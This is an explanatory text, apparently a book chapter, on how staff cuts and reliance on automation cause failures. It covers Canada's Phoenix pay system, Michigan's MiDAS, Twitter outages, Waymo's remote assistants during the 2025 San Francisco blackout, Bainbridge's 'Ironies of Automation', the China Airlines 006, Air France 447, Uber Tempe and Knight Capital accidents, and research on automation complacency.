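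People caused these failures, the h in the formula, so they would not have happened if no one had been at work. The staff cuts may still have made them more likely, by leaving fewer colleagues to question a change before it went out. The cuts probably also made the outages longer. Some junior employees were looking after services they had never worked on. One employee who had kept their job through the first layoffs had no colleagues left to ask, but could still find an answer 99% of the time by searching for the error message in Slack, the company's chat system. Then the company cut off access to Slack for several days, and when it came back, thousands of old channels had been archived.

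The Twitter case does not isolate the effect of cutting staff, because Musk's company was changing the product at the same time and also closed one of its main data centres. Without knowing how many changes the company made before and after the takeover, nobody can tell whether each change had become riskier or there were just more of them. Some of the remaining employees agreed with Musk that the code was already brittle, and one blamed shortcuts taken under the old management. The outage counts also cover only the first few months after the cuts, so they cannot show whether the site recovered as the remaining engineers learned more about it.

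### Why some systems fail sooner than others

| | Phoenix | MiDAS | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organisation removed | About 1,200 pay advisors' posts | Human judgement in many fraud decisions, after 432 layoffs | More than 5,500 of 7,500 staff |
| What took its place | 460 advisors, many of them new, 90 support staff and unfinished software | Fixed rules | Automation that the engineers had already built |
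| What followed | A backlog that doubled before the launch and then grew fivefold | Tens of thousands of reversed fraud findings | More frequent outages |
| Return to the old way of working | None, with a new system due in about 2031 | Staff took decisions again after 22 months | Engineers could usually undo a bad change within hours |

Much of the difference in speed comes from how often the work needs a person. Employees are promoted, change jobs and go on leave every day, and an advisor has to process each change, so Miramichi fell behind as soon as requests outpaced its staff. Twitter's cache team had one alert a week. If one alert in fifty needed knowledge that only a departed engineer had, the caches would run for about a year, on average, before anyone missed that engineer. A manager could easily take that year as proof that the engineer was unnecessary.

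The order of events mattered too. Tejo did the work by hand, automated it, then stayed to watch the tools in use and repair them before leaving. Canada's pay advisors had comparable knowledge of their own work, but the project team never gave their departments a full list of Phoenix's functions to check or approve. The government then removed many of the advisors by a date it had set when it still expected the software to do much more. As a result, people who had never done the job before had to deal with Phoenix's bugs.

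Earlier investment in automation helps only if the automation does the right thing. MiDAS could decide a case overnight without anyone present, but a finding of fraud required an intention to deceive, and MiDAS had no way to determine intent. Its decisions were bad from the first month, and the agency took almost two years to stop them. A system can fail quickly and still appear to be working if the people it harms have no easy way to report it. Twitter's users noticed an outage within seconds and complained immediately, while many of the people MiDAS accused learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

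Making fewer changes to a system can give a smaller team more time. All three Twitter outages with a published cause followed a change or deletion by an employee, so a freeze on new features might have prevented some of them. Payroll changes are harder to postpone. In April 2017, for example, Canada's pay staff had to start applying new union agreements that gave some employees raises backdated by as much as four years, and Phoenix could not process almost 40% of the increases automatically. But the government could have introduced Phoenix more slowly. To save money, the executives had cut the time between moving the first and second groups of departments to Phoenix from seven months to two, which left very little time to learn from the first group.

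Spare capacity also delays failures, and a site that gives some up by closing a data centre it does not currently need will work just as well the next morning. Twitter's good record in the weeks after the layoffs therefore partly reflected reserves that earlier managers had paid for and the new managers were reducing.

How long a failure lasts depends largely on whether the organisation can return to its earlier way of working. Twitter's engineers could restore a backup or reverse a change if somebody worked out which one. Michigan could give fraud decisions back to its staff because it still employed people able to make them, although this did not restore the houses people had lost. Canada had much less to return to. The department finished its emergency plan less than two weeks before the launch, and in all but one of the plan's scenarios Phoenix would keep running while staff dealt with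 the problem. When the department began hiring more people in 2017, the job could take them years to learn. Statistics Canada had been more cautious and paid its temporary workers for the 2016 census through its existing system instead of Phoenix.

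## What happens when too few people are on call?

Canada's pay centre in Miramichi was short of staff every working day. A company can also have enough staff almost every day of the year but run short within minutes if all its machines need help at once. This happened to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

### Advice and remote driving

A Waymo car does its own steering and braking. In an ambiguous situation, its software can send a request to a *remote assistant*, a worker in an operations centre who reviews the situation and sends back information or advice. The job ranges from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, an exchange typically lasts seconds, the software can reject the advice, and the assistant then returns to a pool to wait for a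 request from any other car.

In *remote driving*, a person controls the car's movement over the network. Tesla told the same senator that its operators may do this at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training. If video reaches a remote driver late, the car may hit something, whereas late advice usually just keeps the car waiting.

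Remote assistants do not watch the cars between requests, so they can't catch a mistake when the software has not asked for help. Watching for such mistakes was the job of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Assistants can also cause failures. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The software was supposed to reject unsafe advice, but it followed the assistant's.

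### How often the cars need help

The best public figures come from Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors. In November 2023, shortly after Cruise took its driverless cars off the road after one dragged a pedestrian, the New York Times reported that its workers intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Cruise told CNBC that its cars averaged one human assistance session every four to five miles, and that these sessions took up 2–4% of their time on the road (*Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles*, 2023). It had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and the assistants answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds.

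Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that cars often opened a session before it was certain they would need help, and that many resolved the problem before a person looked. Many other sessions were quick requests to confirm that the car could proceed. Therefore, neither the number of sessions nor the number of Amazon sales that people reviewed is a count of failures.

Cruise's figures also give a rough idea of its spare capacity. Fifteen cars that each need help 2% of the time occupy 0.3 of an assistant on average, and 20 cars at 4% occupy 0.8. Demand could therefore have grown to between 1.25 and about 3.3 times its level before every assistant was busy. The margin was probably larger, because some sessions took up no one's time.

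Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drive more than four million miles a week. That is about 43 cars for each assistant, although some of the cars will be parked. This is many more cars per assistant than Cruise had, but Waymo's cars may need less help. Waymo has not published how often they request it. According to the letter to Markey, half of the assistants are in the Philippines and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan.

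All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it was not relevant to judging the software, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. That is a reasonable objection to treating requests as faults, but working out whether 70 assistants are enough requires knowing how many requests they receive, including on unusually busy days.

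### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

This timeline combines the accounts in Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026) and the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

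| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights fail |
| 14:20 | A fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests begin to far exceed their usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
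| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. The car at the substation may have stopped because of the fire, so it does not necessarily contradict this. But the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing that problems began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

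City dispatchers also had to wait when they called Waymo's hotline for emergency services. They called 31 times and spent most of two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the mayor eventually called Waymo's chief executive. The same event created extra work for both Waymo's assistants and its hotline staff, so the city could not rely on one when the other was overloaded.

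Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, a figure that KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) misreported as the number of cars. Not all of the stops were at dark signals, and some were ordinary traffic delays. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo did not publish how long the stops lasted, which makes that percentage less reassuring, because a car that drove on after forty minutes counts the same as one that drove on after three.

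Waymo knew of 62 cars that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved, and two that emergency workers had moved. City records list at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved stalled cars, and the city thinks the real number is higher because its staff were too busy to write things down. These were hidden interventions by people who did not work for Waymo. The city does not blame Waymo for the whole disruption. Emergency calls rose by about 40% that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars.

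Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reported that the cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the outage had produced a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and the assistants had fallen behind. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Outside experts had initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the assistants.

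Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The two are not entirely separate, because the software's rule was to wait for an answer, which was sensible as long as someone was free to give one. As the fleet grew, that rule could block far more streets.

### Saturation

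*Saturation* is the point at which requests for help arrive faster than people can answer them. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, ten assistants each need 30 seconds to deal with a request. On an ordinary day, each car makes one request every two hours, so the fleet makes 500 requests an hour, enough to keep about four assistants busy. If the cars run into difficulty independently, only about one request in a hundred will arrive when all ten assistants are busy.

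Then the traffic lights fail, and each car needs help after every five minutes of driving. An assistant takes 30 seconds to deal with each request, so keeping up with all 1,000 cars would take about 91 assistants. The ten assistants can answer only 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and spends almost 45 waiting in the queue. At any moment, about 900 of the cars are standing still.

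The queue also forms quickly. In the first five minutes, about 1,000 requests arrive and the assistants answer 100 of them. By then the fleet has stopped, and a manager who takes an hour to decide what to do will have left it stopped for 55 minutes.

Partial remedies still leave long waits. With twice as many assistants, each car waits almost 20 minutes for every five it drives. If the cars instead need help half as often, twice as many are moving at any moment, but the wait falls only from about 45 minutes to 40, because the same ten people are serving the same 1,000 cars. The long waits disappear only when demand no longer exceeds what the assistants can handle.

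All of this would barely change the company's annual statistics. The fleet makes about 4.4 million requests in a normal year, and one saturated hour adds 1,200 slow answers, so the company could truthfully report that it answers 99% of requests immediately. Cruise's figure of 98% within three seconds is a similar statistic, so it is good evidence about ordinary days but almost none about a blackout.

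The number of people needed on call depends on whether the cars need help at different times or all at once. Demand is *correlated* when one event causes many requests at once. Robotaxi fleets are especially prone to this because the cars run much the same software and tend to need help in the same situations. A thousand human taxi drivers facing the same dark traffic lights would each decide what to do without joining a queue. But shared software also has an advantage, because one update can remove the need for help with a particular situation across the whole fleet.

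A real fleet could do better or worse than this example. Some cars will resolve the problem themselves while they wait, but stopped cars can also block each other. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noticed this in pictures of robotaxis in San Francisco. An assistant might have to free one car before another could move, which is difficult if the system treats every car separately. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor queue management could cause much longer delays than a shortage of assistants alone.

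A rough calculation gives some support to Smith's view. Suppose that Waymo had 70 assistants on duty that evening, as it did in February, and that half of them were busy with other cities. At 30 seconds a request, the other 35 could answer 4,200 requests an hour. If each of the 7,000 dark signals had produced one request, those assistants could have answered them all in under two hours, and the lights were out for much longer. So either the requests came in a very sharp peak, or each took far longer than 30 seconds, or cars sent several requests for the same signal, or something kept free assistants from reaching the cars that needed them. For example, perhaps too few assistants had the right certificate, since Waymo sends each kind of request only to those certified for it. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is correct without its request log.

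### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests about dark signals. It has also set up an alert for sudden increases in such requests. At the city hearing in March 2026, it said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. According to the SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the company had also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. A state law required Waymo to have a hotline by July 2026 that would connect emergency workers to a person within 30 seconds.

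Marking blackouts is probably the most useful of these changes, because it removes much of the demand that caused the backlog. It also lets cars cross some dark junctions without a check that Waymo once thought prudent. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest the added risk is small, though assistants had confirmed an unknown number of them.

The change helps much less with other events that could cause problems for a whole fleet. In San Francisco, police officers had to direct traffic by hand at some junctions. Eleven months later, Waymo issued a recall partly because its cars had trouble at junctions where someone was directing traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. If a car sends a request for help when an officer waves it through, a large blackout could still produce a surge of requests.

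Two other companies described different precautions to Markey. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and offers fewer rides when they have too much to do. This can prevent a queue if demand rises gradually, but it can't help cars that are already stuck. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says a truck will make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no one answers its request. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection. But Waymo says the problem in San Francisco was that its assistants took too long to answer, and some cars waited at the junctions. Pulling over is also harder on a crowded city street than on a freeway with a shoulder.

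### The crash record

A car can need human help and still drive safely. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's own analysis, the cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

The insurance industry's research institute, IIHS, found a similar advantage in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The comparison covered roughly 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the cars drove mostly on slower city streets, and that the human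 average includes drunk and tired drivers. In Austin, where Waymo was still testing, its crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers'. These are good reasons to doubt the exact percentages, but they probably don't explain a difference this large.

Remote assistants may have contributed to this record, for instance by confirming that a junction was clear. They cannot have prevented many crashes by reacting to sudden danger, because they take seconds to answer and a car often has to brake in less than one. The software therefore deserves most of the credit for avoiding collisions, unlike at Presto, where remote workers entered every order. The cars may also crash so seldom partly because they stop when the software is unsure. But the crash rate does not include the times cars stood still in San Francisco, such as when one held up the ambulance for 40 minutes.

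## Why does automation surprise the people who supervise it?

When a Waymo car cannot determine with confidence how to handle a junction, it stops and requests help from a person. Many automated systems instead keep running while a fault grows, or switch off and leave someone to take over at once. That person first has to work out what the machine has been doing.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic explanation of why supervising automation often goes badly. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

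The argument starts with designers who think operators are unreliable and automate as much of the operators' work as possible. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for doing them. Operators usually have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Taking over from the automation requires skills that fade without use. Experienced operators can change a plant's output level smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot, correct and overshoot again. An expert who has spent years watching the automation may control the plant like a beginner. When the output swings, the expert can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last adjustment.

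An operator also needs a picture of what the plant is currently doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act with a much less complete picture. A takeover also usually means something has gone wrong, so it calls for unusual actions. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

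Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If designers installed the computer because it makes better decisions than a person, its supervisor cannot check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

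Bainbridge also points out that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the failure is beyond control. Suppose a controller keeps a tank at 80°C by opening a steam valve. As the heater clogs up, the controller opens the valve further, and the temperature stays at 80°C until the valve is fully open. An operator who watches only the temperature notices the fault only after that, when the controller can no longer correct for it.

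The other point is that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and later generations would not have those skills. Suppose a plant has 20 faults a month, and former manual operators catch 95% of them while newcomers catch 75%. Visible failures would rise from one a month when the plant opens to five once the old staff have retired, although the automation has not changed. A manager who judged the automation by its first few years would overestimate its reliability.

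Automation can still make a plant more reliable overall. If automation cuts the underlying faults from 100 a month to 10, and operators who lack practice catch 80% of them instead of 95%, visible failures fall from five a month to two. The catch rate would have to fall to 50% to cancel out the gain. But the remaining failures may be more serious, because they are the ones the automation could not handle. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

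The five-page paper is based on other people's studies and on experience in industry. It explains how takeovers can go wrong but doesn't estimate how often they do. Researchers have since tried to measure the effects in experiments.

### Automation surprise and mode confusion

Bainbridge was mostly concerned with what happens to operators. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots in highly automated cockpits and looked more closely at how pilots and machines interact. They used the term *automation surprise* for cases where automation does something its supervisor did not expect or cannot explain. Surprised pilots tended to ask what the automation was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next.

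Sarter and Woods thought automation was most likely to surprise pilots when it acted without an immediate command, the pilot's mental model of it had gaps, and the displays gave only weak clues about what it was doing. The Lion Air crews faced an extreme case, because MCAS moved the stabiliser by itself and was not mentioned in their manual or training.

*Mode confusion* is a common kind of automation surprise. A *mode* is a setting that determines how a machine responds to a given input. Suppose a pilot enters "3.2" to begin a descent. In one mode, this sets a descent angle of 3.2 degrees, which at a ground speed of 140 knots means losing about 800 feet a minute. In another, it sets a descent rate of 3,200 feet a minute, four times as fast. A pilot who is mistaken about the mode may therefore enter the right number and still descend dangerously fast. Modes can also change on their own, for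 example when a sensor fails, so pilots can't rely on remembering the last setting.

Official investigators have documented several accidents in which people misunderstood their automation in different ways. These cases show how a surprise can lead to disaster, but not how often it does.

### China Airlines flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP carrying 274 people was cruising at 41,000 feet northwest of San Francisco. At 10:11, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the outer right engine failed to speed up with the others. About a minute and a half later, it lost power completely.

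With more thrust on the left, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. Pilots normally correct this with the rudder, but the autopilot could move only the surfaces on the wings. It kept the wings level by turning the control wheel further and further to the left.

| Local time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
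| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | About 23° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

In the first 73 seconds of the table, the autopilot used up its remaining ability to correct, while the bank angle barely changed. This is the camouflage Bainbridge described, and Woods and Branlat call the pattern decompensation. The position of the control wheel showed the problem, but the captain's hands were not on the wheel, and pilots don't normally check its position when they scan their instruments. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the coming loss of control.

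The captain was watching the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, and took control of an aircraft that had already rolled far onto its side. The instruments that show the aircraft's angle to the horizon moved so strangely that the crew thought they had failed. The NTSB found that the instruments were working and that the pilots had become disoriented.

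The aircraft rolled almost all the way round and fell nearly 31,000 feet in under two and a half minutes. The pull-outs subjected everyone on board to about five times the force of gravity, and large pieces of the horizontal tail broke off. The captain regained control after the aircraft came out of the clouds at about 11,000 feet, and landed in San Francisco. Everyone survived, but two people were seriously injured.

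The masking explains why the captain did not notice the imbalance at first, but not the 52 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, when the aircraft was visibly banking to the right. The instrument that showed the bank was next to the airspeed indicator he was watching.

### Air France flight 447

In the early hours of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying over the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil aviation investigators, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. When the computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, the autopilot disconnected.

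| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What the pilots could see or hear | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | A warning, and displayed speeds that suddenly fell | The co-pilot on the right took control and pulled the nose up |
| 11 seconds | Several failure messages | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | A correct speed again on the left-hand display | The pilot flying made some nose-down inputs, but the aircraft kept climbing |
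| 46 seconds | A stall warning that lasted 54 seconds | The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | A descent of about 10,000 feet a minute, and silence from the stall warning | The captain returned but did not recognise the stall |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | | The aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board |

A wing *stalls* when it meets the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The aircraft had climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed all the way, and neither pilot ever mentioned a stall.

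The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but none of the failure messages showed this to the crew. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the crew to worry about flying too fast. The aircraft had also switched to a different set of control rules, called *alternate law*, without the usual protection against stalling. The other co-pilot read this out, but the BEA thought the pilot flying may not have understood what it meant.

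A mode change probably made things worse. The *flight director* draws crossbars on the display to show the pilot how to steer. The bars disappeared when the airspeed readings failed, then came back by themselves. Before the failure they had shown how to hold altitude, but shortly before the long stall warning they began showing how to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the change, and the BEA thought the pilot flying had probably followed the bars.

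The stall warning then became misleading. It depended on measurements of the wing's angle to the air, which the computers rejected whenever the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice he reacted by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. To someone who did not know the 60-knot rule, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall, although it was the correct action.

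Bainbridge's argument fits much of what happened. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude, where small changes of angle bring an aircraft close to a stall. They had seconds to work out what was happening from instruments that contradicted each other. The co-pilot who was not flying prolonged the confusion by switching the flying pilot's display to another data source just before the speed from the original source became correct.

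### Uber's test car in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
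|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The car detects the pedestrian but never classifies her correctly |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and that it cannot brake hard enough to avoid it |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and to rely on the operator instead. Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. According to *Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, developers had disabled Uber's own emergency braking because it behaved erratically. The car alerted the operator about a fifth of a second before impact.

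The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to take over. An operator watching the road would not have needed it. At 45 mph a car covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds, and a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 200 feet to stop. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, immediate hard braking by the software could have cut the speed at impact by perhaps half.

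The arrangement therefore depended on one person watching the road continuously while the car drove itself round a route she had already completed once that evening. Bainbridge thought people could not keep up this task. Uber used to put two people in each car, but it removed the second less than five months before the crash (Fortune, 2019). A camera filmed the operators, so managers could have checked whether they were watching the road, but the NTSB found that managers rarely checked.

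### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of a software fault. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a function that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. The router's code still contained an old function called Power Peg. In 2005 programmers had moved the part that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and nobody had tested the function afterwards. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the switch that turned on Power Peg. The technician who copied the new code missed one of the router's eight servers.

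On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second.

Knight's staff had some warning. Starting at 8:01 that morning, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails mentioning an error, "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

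After the market opened, senior staff at Knight could see a large volume of unwanted shares building up in one account. That account also received shares from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the unwanted ones were coming from. The monitoring screen had no automatic alarm, did not show the account's $2 million limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, an average of nearly $2.5 million for every second the fault lasted. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

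The engineers tried to fix the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. That made the fault worse, because those servers also still had Power Peg, and new orders now activated it there. If customers' orders were spread evenly, a fault that had affected one order in eight could now affect every order.

Undoing the latest change is usually sensible, and the engineers presumably believed that all eight servers had the new code, so it seemed the likely cause. They were wrong about the state of their own system, and could have learned this from the 97 e-mails that named Power Peg.

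Knight's engineers could have stopped the firm's trading, but the Air France pilots could not stop their aircraft in mid-air. Bainbridge thought that a machine should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

### Were these simply human errors?

In all four cases, the investigators found that people had made serious mistakes, but they also identified automation as a factor.

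| | What people did wrong | What else the investigators criticised |
|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | The captain was preoccupied with the engine and failed to monitor his instruments | His over-reliance on the autopilot |
| Air France 447 | The crew upset the flight path and never recognised the stall | Training, cockpit displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents |
| Uber | The operator was looking at her phone | Uber's risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there |
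| Knight Capital | A technician missed a server and staff did not act on the e-mails | The lack of a second check, automatic limits and a plan for incidents |

The objection is strongest for China Airlines. The same engine had lost power at high altitude on two other flights in the previous four days, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued safely. The NTSB cited those flights as proof that the captain had enough time. It urged US regulators to finish developing a training programme in crew coordination, but it issued no new recommendations, even though other captains were still using autopilots that could hide the same imbalance.

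The evidence on Air France is more mixed. The BEA looked at earlier flights on which an Airbus had lost its speed readings in cruise. Crews never carried out the emergency manoeuvre, and almost all of those who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. Different pilots would probably have reacted the same way in these respects. But the other crews kept their aircraft close to the intended path, whereas the Air France pilot kept pulling the nose up. The BEA offered several possible reasons for this but could not choose between them.

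The Air France crash belongs mostly to h, the failures that people cause. Even in alternate law, the aircraft would have stayed roughly level if the pilot had left the nose alone, and the speed readings came back within about a minute. So "human error" is accurate, but h also depends on what the automation shows people. A pilot is more likely to pull up if the display shows a command to climb and the stall warning stops when he pulls up. The BEA's 41 recommendations included training for stalls at high altitude and giving pilots a direct reading of the wing's angle to the air.

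The operator of a self-driving car can watch television at the wheel for much longer than someone driving an ordinary car, who would soon leave the road. The NTSB called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, in which people trust a machine so much that they stop checking it. Watching television may have been individual misconduct, but Uber could have expected some of its operators to do it. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars and began monitoring in real time whether operators were paying attention.

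The original mistake at Knight was an ordinary one. If a careful technician misses one server in every thousand and the firm updates eight servers a week, it should expect a missed server about once every two and a half years, whoever does the job. If a colleague checked each update and caught nine out of ten mistakes, a missed server would go unnoticed only about once every 24 years, but the SEC found that Knight did not require anyone to check.

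## What do experiments show about monitoring, takeover and skill?

Uber's operator in Tempe was watching television when the car's software failed. The crash alone is not enough to tell how much of that inattention came from the automation and how much from the person. Experiments can help separate the two. Researchers give similar people the same job with different amounts of automation, make the automation fail, and compare how well they cope. However, most participants are students who have spent an hour or two on a simplified task, and the automation usually fails several times in that period, far more often than most automation does at work.

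### Watching a machine that is usually right

The best-known experiments on monitoring come from a group at the Catholic University of America. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

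For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. The switching routine's average reliability lay between the two constant levels. The difference therefore probably came from the constancy itself, because changes in reliability remind people that the routine can fail.

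In a further test, participants only watched the systems, with no steering or fuel to manage. They detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So the displays were clear enough, and people missed failures when other work competed for their attention. A payroll office will therefore overestimate how many wrong payments its clerks catch if it tests them when they have nothing else to do.

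These results do not show that anyone was lazy, although the word "complacency" suggests it. Suppose that checking the gauges takes one second and that a malfunction does harm unless somebody notices it within ten seconds. Catching every malfunction then takes 360 checks an hour, or six minutes of attention. If the automation misses one malfunction an hour, the operator catches one for every six minutes of checking. If it misses one in a working year of 2,000 hours, the operator has to take 200 hours from other tasks to catch it. A sensible person would check less often as the automation improved. To show that someone checked too little, a researcher would have to know how much checking was worth doing.

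Alberdi (2009) makes a related objection, that complacency often seems to explain errors that actually come from a more complicated process of deciding under uncertainty. For example, a doctor reading a scan may give less thought to an area that the computer has left unmarked. If the computer is usually right, the absence of a mark is evidence that the area is healthy, and it is reasonable to use that evidence even though it will sometimes lead the doctor to miss a tumour.

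### Complacency and automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence. Complacency and automation bias lead to *errors of omission*, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no warning, and *errors of commission*, in which a person acts on the automation's wrong advice.

Researchers had long treated complacency and automation bias as separate subjects. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed both sets of studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that they overlap, because both depend on attention. Someone who does not look at the underlying information cannot notice that it conflicts with the computer's advice. They found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Both experts and novices showed it,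 and simple practice did not remove it.

Relying on experience as a safeguard is therefore risky. But the review does not show that experts and novices miss failures equally often, and its finding about "simple practice" does not rule out that better kinds of training could work.

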